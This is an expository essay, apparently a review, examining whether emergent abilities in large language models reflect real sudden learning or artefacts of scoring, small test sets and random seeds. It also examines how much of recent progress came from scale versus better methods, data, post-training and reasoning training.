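OpenAI's 2020 curves suggested that a model's arithmetic score can jump while the probability it gives to the right answers rises steadily. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned this observation into a general explanation. They argued that many reported jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers, and that the models themselves had improved smoothly. They did not claim that language models can never acquire abilities suddenly.

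### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Take a task whose answer is five tokens long, and suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p, whatever happens with the others. The chance of getting all five right is p multiplied by itself five times. For an answer of L tokens,

share of answers fully right ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

With L = 5, this gives:

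| Chance of getting each token right | Answers fully right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes, on average, one wrong token from a five-token answer, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first increase raises the share of fully correct answers by 14 percentage points, while the second raises it by 42. A researcher who counts only perfect answers therefore sees models go quickly from hardly being able to do the task to mostly being able to do it.

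The argument ties this to scaling laws through the loss. A loss of ℓ on a token means that the model gave the token a probability of e^(−ℓ), so if the loss on the answer tokens falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, then

share fully right ≈ exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

where c is a constant and α is negative. Suppose the loss per answer token is 2.0 for a small model, and each tenfold increase in size divides it by three. The share of five-token answers that are fully right is then 0.005 percent for the small model, and 4, 33 and 69 percent for the next three. The loss follows a perfect power law throughout.

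Small test sets make the early part of such a curve look even flatter. A model with p = 0.2 gets about 3 answers in 10,000 fully right, and a model with p = 0.3 gets about 24. The second model gets nearly eight times as many right, but on a test of 100 questions both will most likely score zero. If a laboratory has also trained only a few large models, the graph shows a row of zeros followed by one or two high scores.

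The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. For example, someone who forgets to carry a 1 usually gets more than one digit wrong. The researchers use the formula as an approximation and judge it by whether the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the model only has to pick one option. A tiny shift in probability from the most likely wrong option to the right one can make a wrong answer right. This makes the score on one question jump, but a benchmark averages over many questions, and the average will jump only if a large share of the answers become right at about the same model size.

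### GPT-3's arithmetic, rescored

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, after showing them two solved examples. When only exact answers counted, scores on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. By this measure the models improved steadily with size. The researchers also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit in the answer, as p^L implies.

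These smooth curves rest on only four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, because OpenAI offered no others to the public at the time. They leave out the 13-billion-parameter model, where scores on three-digit addition had first jumped. A rough calculation from Brown and colleagues' scores fills part of the gap. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, the chance of getting one digit right would be the cube root of the score. That chance is 0.11 for their smallest model, 0.21 at 6.7 billion parameters, 0.44 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. Single-digit accuracy rises more gradually than whole-answer accuracy, but still unevenly. Doubling the size from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters raised it more than the fiftyfold increase before that. Assuming four-digit answers gives higher numbers but the same uneven rise.

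Berti and colleagues object to edit distance itself. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. An accountant can't use that answer, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Many tasks require a fully correct answer, so a jump in exact answers is a real jump in usefulness. This is compatible with Schaeffer's argument, which is about what happened in the model, not what its users gained. The paper concedes that the best metric depends on what people want, and says its authors knew of no study of whether human judgement has its own thresholds.

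Berti and colleagues also object that the plots with extra test questions use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 look gentle. They are right that this obscures the size of the gain, but a logarithmic axis is a reasonable choice for judging whether someone could have extended the line from the small models to the large one.

But extending the line does not work for three-digit addition. Schaeffer's formula implies that the negative logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in model size, much like the relation OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's programming score. Fitted to the six GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, the formula predicts that the largest model will get about 3 percent of the sums right. The actual figure was 80 percent. The formula's prediction was no better than those of the cruder extrapolations, which gave 1.5 and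 4 percent. A forecaster might have done better with edit distance, but Schaeffer and colleagues chose it three years after GPT-3, when they already knew where the jump was. A scoring rule that smooths a known jump shows how gradual progress could have produced it. To show that the jump was predictable, someone has to choose the rule and make the forecast before the model exists.

### BIG-bench and the vision networks

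Schaeffer and colleagues could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they used the published BIG-bench results to study models they could not test directly. They reasoned that if the abilities themselves jumped, the jumps should appear under any sensible scoring rule. Using the breakthroughness formula, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In Jason Wei's hand-sorted list, more than 92 percent of the jumps appeared under one of two metrics, exact string match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, or multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability.

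The significance of the 92 percent figure depends on how many tasks used those two metrics. If nearly all did, nearly all jumps would appear under them whatever their cause. Schaeffer answers that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the jumps didn't appear under the other metrics. The breakthroughness count also depends on a strict cut-off of 100. Berti and colleagues point out that four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get a breakthroughness of only 8.5, though most people would call the step from 20 to 90 a jump.

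Combining 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families produces tens of thousands of curves. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some will look like sudden breakthroughs by chance, and that researchers who picked out the most dramatic ones had not corrected for this.

A metric that gives partial credit can still change suddenly when performance changes only slightly. Defenders of the jumps have cited sudden gains on such metrics as evidence. Jacob Steinhardt, for instance, had noted a sudden rise in translation from French to English as measured by BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a reference. BLEU usually multiplies together the scores for phrases of one to four words, so the three-word text "hello there general" gets zero even when compared with itself, because it contains no four-word phrase. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues,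 BLEU fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. The translation result therefore doesn't show whether the jump was real or produced by the metric.

They also took tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grading, and rescored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this comparison, one of which had shown no jump originally.

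Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in networks that handle images, where nobody had reported sudden abilities. One family of small networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them, with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off, an "ability" to reconstruct images appeared abruptly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly. These results show that a scoring rule can create a jump that looks like the published ones, but not how many of the published ones arose that way.

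### Thresholds that survive a smoother score

The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found can be used to test the explanation. On four of their twelve tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The four were the multiple-choice exam MMLU, a Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and Chinese.

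Du and colleagues rescored the two exams using the probability the model gave to the correct option, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, and the threshold stayed the same. This probability changes continuously, so a cut-off in the scoring rule can't have produced the flat stretch.

The Brier score seemed to be an exception because it improved even before the threshold. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. Suppose it always gives option A a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, while the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Its average Brier score is 1.02, where lower is better. If it learns to give each option 0.25, the score falls to 0.75, even though its probabilities still don't depend on the question. Du and colleagues found that their models did no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. A Brier score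 can therefore improve smoothly while the model learns nothing relevant, which casts some doubt on the LaMDA result too.

The change that they found is a corner in the curve and not a cliff. Past a loss of 2.2, scores rose gradually. A threshold in loss does imply a threshold in size, if the amount of training text stays fixed:

N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Here η is the threshold loss, L∞ is the floor the loss approaches as models grow, and N₀ and α come from the scaling law. If α is 0.34, as in Hoffmann's original formula, an ability whose threshold is half as far above the floor as another's needs nearly eight times as many parameters. But the threshold of 2.2 applies to one mixture of text and one tokenizer, so another laboratory can't simply look for 2.2 in its own loss curves.

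Other experiments confirm that some thresholds are not caused by scoring. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Until the biographies made up a certain share of the text, a model memorised almost none of the facts in them, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Past that point, learning increased sharply, and a similar transition appeared as models grew. Both transitions were visible in the loss on the biographies. Gu and colleagues propose that a model of limited size does best by using its capacity where it reduces loss the most, so storing rare facts isn't worthwhile until the model is big enough or the facts are common enough.

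Loss doesn't fully predict when this happens. Berti and colleagues also report an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who taught Basque to two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy further on Basque alone and the other on Basque with 20 percent English mixed in. Both ended with almost the same loss on Basque text. The copy trained with some English gained eight points on Basque tests within 2,000 training steps, while the other never made a similar gain. Training on Basque alone had destroyed most of that copy's ability to learn from examples in the input.

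### Abilities that depend on solved examples

That ability, which researchers call in-context learning, may account for many of the reported jumps, because most of the tests behind them included solved examples in the model's input. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models from four families, GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon, on 22 tasks. Without the examples, the sudden jumps disappeared and the models did only slightly better than guessing, except on two tasks. One tested knowledge about Hinduism, which requires memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words, which requires a feel for the form of language.

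Lu concluded that large models had become better at working out from examples what the tester wanted, and combined this ability with memory and a knowledge of language, rather than acquiring dozens of separate reasoning skills. If so, the long lists of emergent abilities include the same change many times.

GPT-3's addition results don't fit this account well, since the largest model got 34 percent of three-digit sums right with no examples. The account also leaves a jump unexplained, because larger models still had to become good at using examples, and several teams have found that this ability appears abruptly during training. Berti and colleagues add that later models, such as OpenAI's o3, do very well on hard reasoning tests. But those models have had much more post-training, so their scores don't show what GPT-3 could do without examples.

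### Luck in training

Nearly every graph of a sudden ability shows one model at each size. But two models of the same size, trained on the same text, can turn out differently, because training starts from random parameter values and presents the text in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Training a large model is so expensive that laboratories seldom repeat it with a different seed.

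For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a team at Harvard trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some networks nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. The typical result jumped from failure to success at a particular size, while the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually over the same range of sizes.

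A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a network's chance of learning a skill is 5, 35, 65 and 95 percent at four increasing sizes. The average over many networks rises in equal steps. But a laboratory that trains one network at each size will see a single jump from failure to success about four times out of five, and the jump can come at the second, third or fourth size. About one time in nine, the skill will appear at the second size, vanish at the third and return at the fourth.

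This makes the jumps more real than Schaeffer's account allows, because each network either has the skill or lacks it. It also ties them less closely to size than Wei's account does, because the size at which a single series of models jumps is partly luck. To check that exact scoring had not created the two groups, the Harvard team also measured the largest loss on any token in each answer, which changes continuously, and still found two groups. There was still a true minimum, since one-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. Successful networks appeared suddenly at three layers, well before most networks succeeded.

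*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* tested whether the same happens in language models. The researchers took a trained model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values, and trained 80 such versions further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most versions scored near zero on them. At 10 percent, the versions split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. When the share was above 20 percent, all versions reached at least that score. A model three times as large did so reliably with a share of 10 percent. The loss on the MMLU questions showed the same split, while the loss on ordinary training text varied smoothly from one version to the next.

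The higher-scoring models in this experiment had mainly learned a modest skill, answering with one of the four letters, which the models that scored near zero failed to do. The experiment also resets part of a trained model, which takes less compute than training 80 models from scratch but is not equivalent. Nobody has trained 80 copies of PaLM, so no one knows whether its success on the Word in Context test would repeat.

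### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

If some abilities do arrive suddenly, the smoothness of the loss curve needs explaining. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the curve is smooth because it averages over many sudden gains. They assume that predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given one or not. They also assume that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that how often each one is needed to predict text follows a power law.

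Suppose the most common skill helps with 3,600 tokens in some body of text, and the kth most common skill helps with 3,600/k². The next skills help with 900, 400, 225, 144 and 100 tokens, and so on without end. A network that lacks the skill for a token gets that token badly wrong.

| Skills learned | Tokens still predicted badly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,322 |
| 2 | 1,422 |
| 4 | 797 |
| 8 | 423 |
| 16 | 218 |

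Each doubling of the number of skills cuts the errors nearly in half, and the errors fit a power law more closely further down the list. Yet the network learned each skill all at once. When it learned the sixth, its score on a benchmark made up only of tokens that need that skill would have gone from zero to perfect, while its total errors fell from 653 to 553.

In general, if the frequency of skill k is proportional to k^−(α+1) and the network has learned the n most common skills, the loss above its floor is proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the loss follows a power law in size with exponent α. The model also predicts an exponent of α/(α+1) for the amount of data, because a network needs more text to see enough examples of a rarer skill.

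Michaud and colleagues first checked that this can happen. They designed an artificial problem to fit the theory, with 500 subtasks, some far more common than others, and trained small networks on it. The loss on each subtask dropped suddenly at a different network size or amount of data, while the overall loss followed a power law.

Real text fits the theory less neatly. In a family of public language models called Pythia, the loss on some single tokens dropped suddenly at one model size. On most tokens it fell at several sizes. According to the theory, this is because those tokens draw on many skills at once. To estimate how common the skills are, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same parameters. One group, for example, contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence. The group sizes followed a power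 law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the loss curve. The estimate is uncertain by at least 0.2, so it agrees with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes its riskiest assumption as the idea that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces. The theory is hard to refute because it can treat any gradual curve as a blend of many hidden jumps. The paper also had only one training run at each size, so the sharp drops in loss on single tokens could be luck of the kind that the Harvard team later measured. The theory does establish that a smooth loss curve is no evidence against sudden abilities. Schaeffer's derivation starts from a smooth loss on the answer tokens of a particular task, but the scaling laws guarantee smoothness only for the average loss over all text.

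The theory also suggests that estimating how often a skill helps to predict the training text could show roughly where it falls in the order in which models learn skills. It would also explain why some BIG-bench tasks improved gradually and others suddenly. A task improves gradually if it draws on skills from throughout that order, and suddenly if it depends on a single skill or on several that are close together.

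### Looking inside the network

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested simple skills, such as continuing a string that has already appeared once, in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten versions that differed only in their seed. The paper tracked the probability that each model gave to the one correct next token during training. This probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Neither multiplying errors nor a cut-off in the scoring could have produced this jump, because the test measured the probability of a single token.

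The jump came at different times for different seeds. Some of the smaller models never showed it, but all ten versions with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded on the repeated string. Larger models also learned earlier on average.

The networks' attention changed at the same moment. Attention, which is made up of units called heads, sets how much each earlier token contributes to a transformer's next prediction. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly over the text. Afterwards they put most of their weight on specific tokens, such as the one that had followed the same word earlier. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from just after the jump into the network saved just before it. This alone recovered most of the missing probability. The change in attention therefore helped cause the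 jump.

An artificial task helps to explain why such learning can't be gradual. The network sees 16 random bits and has to say whether three particular bits contain an odd number of 1s. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and a network that has found two of the right three still does no better than chance, so the loss stays flat until it finds all three. When the researchers nudged the network's attention towards the right bits, the networks learned smoothly and almost immediately.

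This is good evidence that some sudden gains come from the learning itself rather than the scoring. But these jumps occurred during the training of very small models, on tests of a single text each, so the finding may not carry over to abilities such as adding three-digit numbers or passing exams. Gradual changes inside a model may also precede a jump. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually form useful internal features while their performance remains poor, then suddenly master the task. Whether such learning counts as sudden depends on whether one measures the network's performance or its internal features.

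Zhao suggests several checks before calling a jump real: replacing exact scoring with a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, rewording the input, removing the solved examples, and looking for an internal measure that changes before the score does. GPT-3's three-digit addition passes some of these. The largest model could still do many of the sums without examples, and the curve still bends when each digit is scored separately. But no one has published an internal record of how GPT-3 learned to add. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unknown which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

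### A test case in Korean

A recent benchmark shows how hard it is to settle this for a real task. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) presents questions that combine knowledge of Korean culture with simple reasoning. In some, the model has to find the date of a holiday, count a few days forwards or backwards, and convert the result to the lunar calendar. In others, it has to work out someone's zodiac animal from hints about age, schooling and polite forms of speech, which takes up to seven steps. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the researchers' estimate, got almost nothing right. Above that, scores rose sharply, and OpenAI's o1 reached 45 percent.

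Next they fitted straight lines to the weaker models' results on each step and used the lines to predict the results of the five best models. The predictions were accurate for all the intermediate steps but failed for the last step, even though in the zodiac questions that step is only a simple division. They concluded that the jump probably came from errors accumulating across the steps and not from a new ability.

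The measurement could plausibly have produced the sudden jumps. A model that gets each of seven steps right 60 percent of the time will solve 3 percent of the questions, and at 90 percent per step it will solve 48 percent. The test also had only 50 questions of each kind, so a model that can solve 1 percent of them will score zero more often than not.

But Son and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and did not multiply the step results together to see whether they give the final scores. Their lines did not predict the final answer, which is the part users care about. Someone who had only the weaker models would have predicted each intermediate step correctly but misjudged whether the next model could do the task. The models also came from different companies, and the rise began between a South Korean model with 32 billion parameters and a Chinese one with 14 billion parameters and three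 times the training text, so more than the amount of compute changed at that point. Scoring probably produced the jump on this benchmark, but it was still a surprise.

### What remains of the third claim

Many of the published cases don't support the third claim, that new abilities appear suddenly at certain model sizes. A graph can show a jump despite steady learning when long answers count only if they are perfect, when the test has few questions, or when each model is many times larger than the last.

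Sudden learning does occur, however. It appears in the probability of single tokens, in the loss on particular kinds of text and in the attention patterns of small models. None of these measures has a cut-off that could make gradual improvement look sudden. For the famous cases in large models, such as addition in GPT-3 or Word in Context in PaLM, the evidence doesn't show how much of the jump came from learning and how much from scoring or luck.

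The weakest part of the claim is that abilities appear "at certain sizes", because the size at which an ability appears varies with the training text, the length of training and the random seed. Du and colleagues note that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. Wei and colleagues had put the threshold on that benchmark at 175 billion parameters for the GPT-3 family.

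Nobody appears to have predicted the model size at which any of the abilities reported between 2020 and 2022 would appear. It is much easier to show afterwards that another score had been rising smoothly. Researchers have since proposed better ways to anticipate new abilities. One, like OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, counts a small model's rare successes over a great many attempts. Another is to fine-tune small models on the task, which Snell and colleagues (2024) found makes some abilities appear at a smaller scale. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which tasks become feasible, rather than the sharpness of the jumps. Knowing that order would at least help a laboratory predict what to expect next. All these methods need some trace of the ability, or of a related one, in existing models. In the artificial task with three hidden bits, a network's answers show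 no such trace until it has found all three.

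## Whether scale was the cause

When a new model beats an old one, size is seldom the only difference. GPT-2 scored 32 percent on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86. Between the two models, OpenAI made the network larger and used more training text, but it also changed the text, adjusted the network's design and training settings, and added training on human ratings. Testers also learned to put solved examples in the input and to ask models to write out their reasoning. The two scores alone don't show how much each change contributed.

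A controlled series of models avoids this problem. Brown and colleagues trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens with nearly the same methods, so when the largest could add three-digit numbers and the smaller ones could not, the difference came from scale. The larger models also used more compute, so the series can't separate the effect of size from that of compute. Series like this are good evidence that scale improves a model when the methods stay the same. But the fourth claim is that the progress of those years came mainly from scale, and testing that directly would require training a GPT-2 design with GPT-4's compute. Nobody has published such an experiment, so researchers have estimated the answer in other ways.

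### How much came from better methods

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. They took Hoffmann's formula for the loss, with N parameters and D training tokens, and let each parameter and token count for more with every passing year:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

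effective tokens = D × e^(b × years)

The fitted values of a and b measure how fast methods improved. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, that reduced the compute needed by a factor of 22,000. Over the same period, the compute that laboratories actually used grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, a little under two thirds of the combined growth from compute and better methods came from compute.

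It is hard to divide the credit between scale and methods because each can make the other more valuable. Suppose a new method alone would raise a score by 10 points, more compute alone by 20, and both together by 40. The extra 10 points come from combining them. Ho and colleagues split such gains using the Shapley value, a standard method that averages each change's contribution over the possible orders of adding the changes. In the example, this gives the new method 15 points and compute 25. For real models, they attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to scale and 5 to 40 percent to methods. For the step from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3, they attributed about 93 percent to scale.

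Ho and colleagues warn that methods and compute improved in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate with any statistical fit. They also count better training text as part of "algorithms". They did not directly observe a 22,000-fold saving anywhere in their data.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested for that saving by removing innovations from a small modern transformer one at a time. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, an older type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Even with generous published estimates for better training text and other changes they had not tested, the total was still below 100.

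They found most of the missing progress when they varied the scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. Switching to Chinchilla's balance of text and parameters multiplies this by 3.7, and all the other changes multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that total comes from the first two changes, whose benefits grow with scale.

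By this estimate, an LSTM trained with a 2023 budget would do no better than a transformer trained with about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, half the compute used to train GPT-1. That budget would have achieved very little without the transformer, and the transformer would have looked like a modest improvement if nobody had been able to afford large training runs. Much of the credit therefore belongs to the combination of the transformer and scale, like the last 10 points in the example, and assigning it to either one requires an arbitrary choice.

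The figure of 352 is an extrapolation from networks of at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope would change it considerably. Researchers have also put much less effort into tuning LSTMs at scale than into tuning transformers. Still, the finding that the gap widens with scale agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 result that LSTMs fell behind on later tokens.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. If each model in the series uses more compute than the last, the series seems to become 63 percent more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM. But it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so it shows no progress against that baseline.

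### Better text

Patel and Han (2026) experimented with training data, which Gundlach's team did not. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they paired published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest collection was about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest collection consisted of pages that a classifier had picked from a much larger web scrape as likely to improve a model. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

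This counts against the fourth claim, because choosing better text is different from adding more of it. But the gains are small compared with the growth in compute. Changing both text and recipe reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.57 per year, or 15 over six years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or about 4,700-fold over six years. On a logarithmic scale, better text and recipes would then account for about a quarter of the combined gain, well within the range that Ho and colleagues gave.

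Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and their largest run used about an eighth of GPT-1's compute. They think careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to store mediocre pages as well as good ones. They also argue that new recipes were valuable mainly because they made it possible to use more compute. Very large training runs tend to break down, because the adjustments to the parameters become enormous or vanish, or because memory runs out. Many innovations fixed such problems, a benefit that a small experiment doesn't measure.

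Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that changing some of the usual assumptions could shift such estimates by nearly a factor of ten. In all of the estimates, scale made the larger contribution to pre-training up to 2023, but none is precise enough to support a figure like "80 percent".

### Smaller models and the thresholds of 2022

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, has made the best-known case against scaling. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) examines whether bigger is always better, and her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relation between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Her evidence is that small models now routinely beat much larger, older ones. Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) outperforms Falcon (180 billion), and Aya 23 (8 billion) outperforms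 BLOOM (176 billion). According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's commentary on the essay, she also plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard and found the same trend throughout.

These large differences are strong evidence against the idea that an ability depends only on the number of parameters. They are weaker evidence against the importance of scale as a whole, because the small Llama-3 had a large training run. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, fifty times as many as GPT-3. By the usual estimate, this took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's compute. But Falcon used about five times as much compute as Llama-3 and still performed worse, so part of the gain must have come from better text and methods.

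Comparing models by compute is therefore fairer than comparing them by parameters. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tracked the least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The score was 15 percent on a scale where guessing earns zero. This minimum fell from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2023 to 2.5 × 10²¹ two years later, a 50-fold drop.

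The lower figure is less than a hundredth of the compute at which Wei and colleagues first saw a GPT-3 model beat chance on ordinary MMLU. It is enough to train a model with one billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, on 400 billion tokens. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the small models, because some of them learn from the answers of a larger "teacher" model whose own training isn't counted, and their developers knew which kinds of test they would face.

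*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same performance, divided by the number the model actually has. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) summarises the earlier paper's finding that the highest density among 29 openly available base models doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls twelvefold in a year, so a score that takes 100 billion today would take about 8 billion next year.

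The trend can't hold for every kind of task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If factual knowledge had followed the densing law, scores at a fixed model size would have risen about 15 percentage points a year. They rose less than 2, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Models with ten times the parameters still scored about 15 points higher. Developers have found ways to fit more reasoning into a small network, but apparently not more facts. This fits the guess by Wei and colleagues that factual questions need enough parameters to store the answers.

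The 2022 thresholds apply to models trained with the methods of that time. For reasoning and exam questions, the thresholds have since moved so far that the original numbers are mainly of historical interest. Model size still matters about as much as it did then for recalling obscure facts.

The best reply to Hooker concerns the top-performing models. Mertens and colleagues analysed 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025, relating MMLU-Pro scores to compute, release period and developer. In their fit, a model that scores 50 percent would score about 69 percent with ten times the compute. Across all the models, differences in compute accounted for only about a third of the differences in score, and two models from the same company could differ 40-fold in how efficiently they used compute. Among the best models of each period, though, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance.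 Shared improvements in methods were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute used for the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold.

Hooker and Mertens can both be right, because developers can match last year's performance with far less scale but have so far needed more to reach the best performance in the world. But the reply has weaknesses. Companies that can afford the most compute can also afford the best researchers and text, and the analysis removes only each company's average advantage. Companies also keep the compute of many leading models secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Finally, the data stop just as long training in reasoning was taking over as another way to improve models, and the top model at the end of the period, GPT-4.5, had no such training.

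### What post-training added

A model pre-trained on text continues whatever text it is given, so it might well respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI showed in 2022 how much this matters to users. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model trained on human feedback to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. The smaller model followed people's instructions, though it contained much less knowledge.

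Human-feedback training barely changed GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exams, which was 73.7 percent before the training and 74.0 percent after. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pre-training. Human-feedback training did, however, greatly improve the model's performance on TruthfulQA.

Prompting a model to write out its reasoning is a third case, since it changes neither the model's parameters nor its training. PaLM solved 58 percent of the GSM8K school mathematics problems when the solved examples in its prompt included the reasoning, but only about 18 percent when they gave just the answers. A researcher who compared the higher score with an older model's direct answers would have attributed the prompt's effect to scale. But in 2022 this kind of prompt helped only large models, so it relied on something that small models lacked.

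In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of public models to estimate a ceiling for each amount of pre-training compute, defined as the score that only the best 2 percent of post-trained models exceed. Models that had only been pre-trained were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, which tests a lot of knowledge, but far below it on hard mathematics and following instructions.

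The ceiling rose with compute much more reliably than the scores of pre-trained models did. Among those models, a larger one quite often did worse than a smaller one. This supports a modest version of the fourth claim, that pre-training compute sets how good a model can become and post-training determines how much of that potential it reaches. On four of the six tests, a ceiling fitted to earlier models held for later ones to within 2 percentage points. In mathematics, the ceiling for a given amount of pre-training compute rose each year.

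### Reasoning training and longer answers

Developers changed their methods most in mathematics. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times and a program checks each result, so no human has to write out or grade the reasoning. The training software then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

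This gives developers two new ways to use more compute: they can train on more attempts, or let the finished model write more before answering. A chain of reasoning ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much compute. OpenAI published a graph for each method, showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning or for answering. The graphs resembled the scaling curves of 2020, but their vertical axes showed scores on one kind of problem, and their horizontal axes had no numbers, so outsiders could not fit a formula.

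The switch to reasoning models had a large effect on progress. Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimate that it was comparable to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it made answers more expensive. Epoch AI notes that growth in the length of tasks models can complete, as measured by METR, also sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

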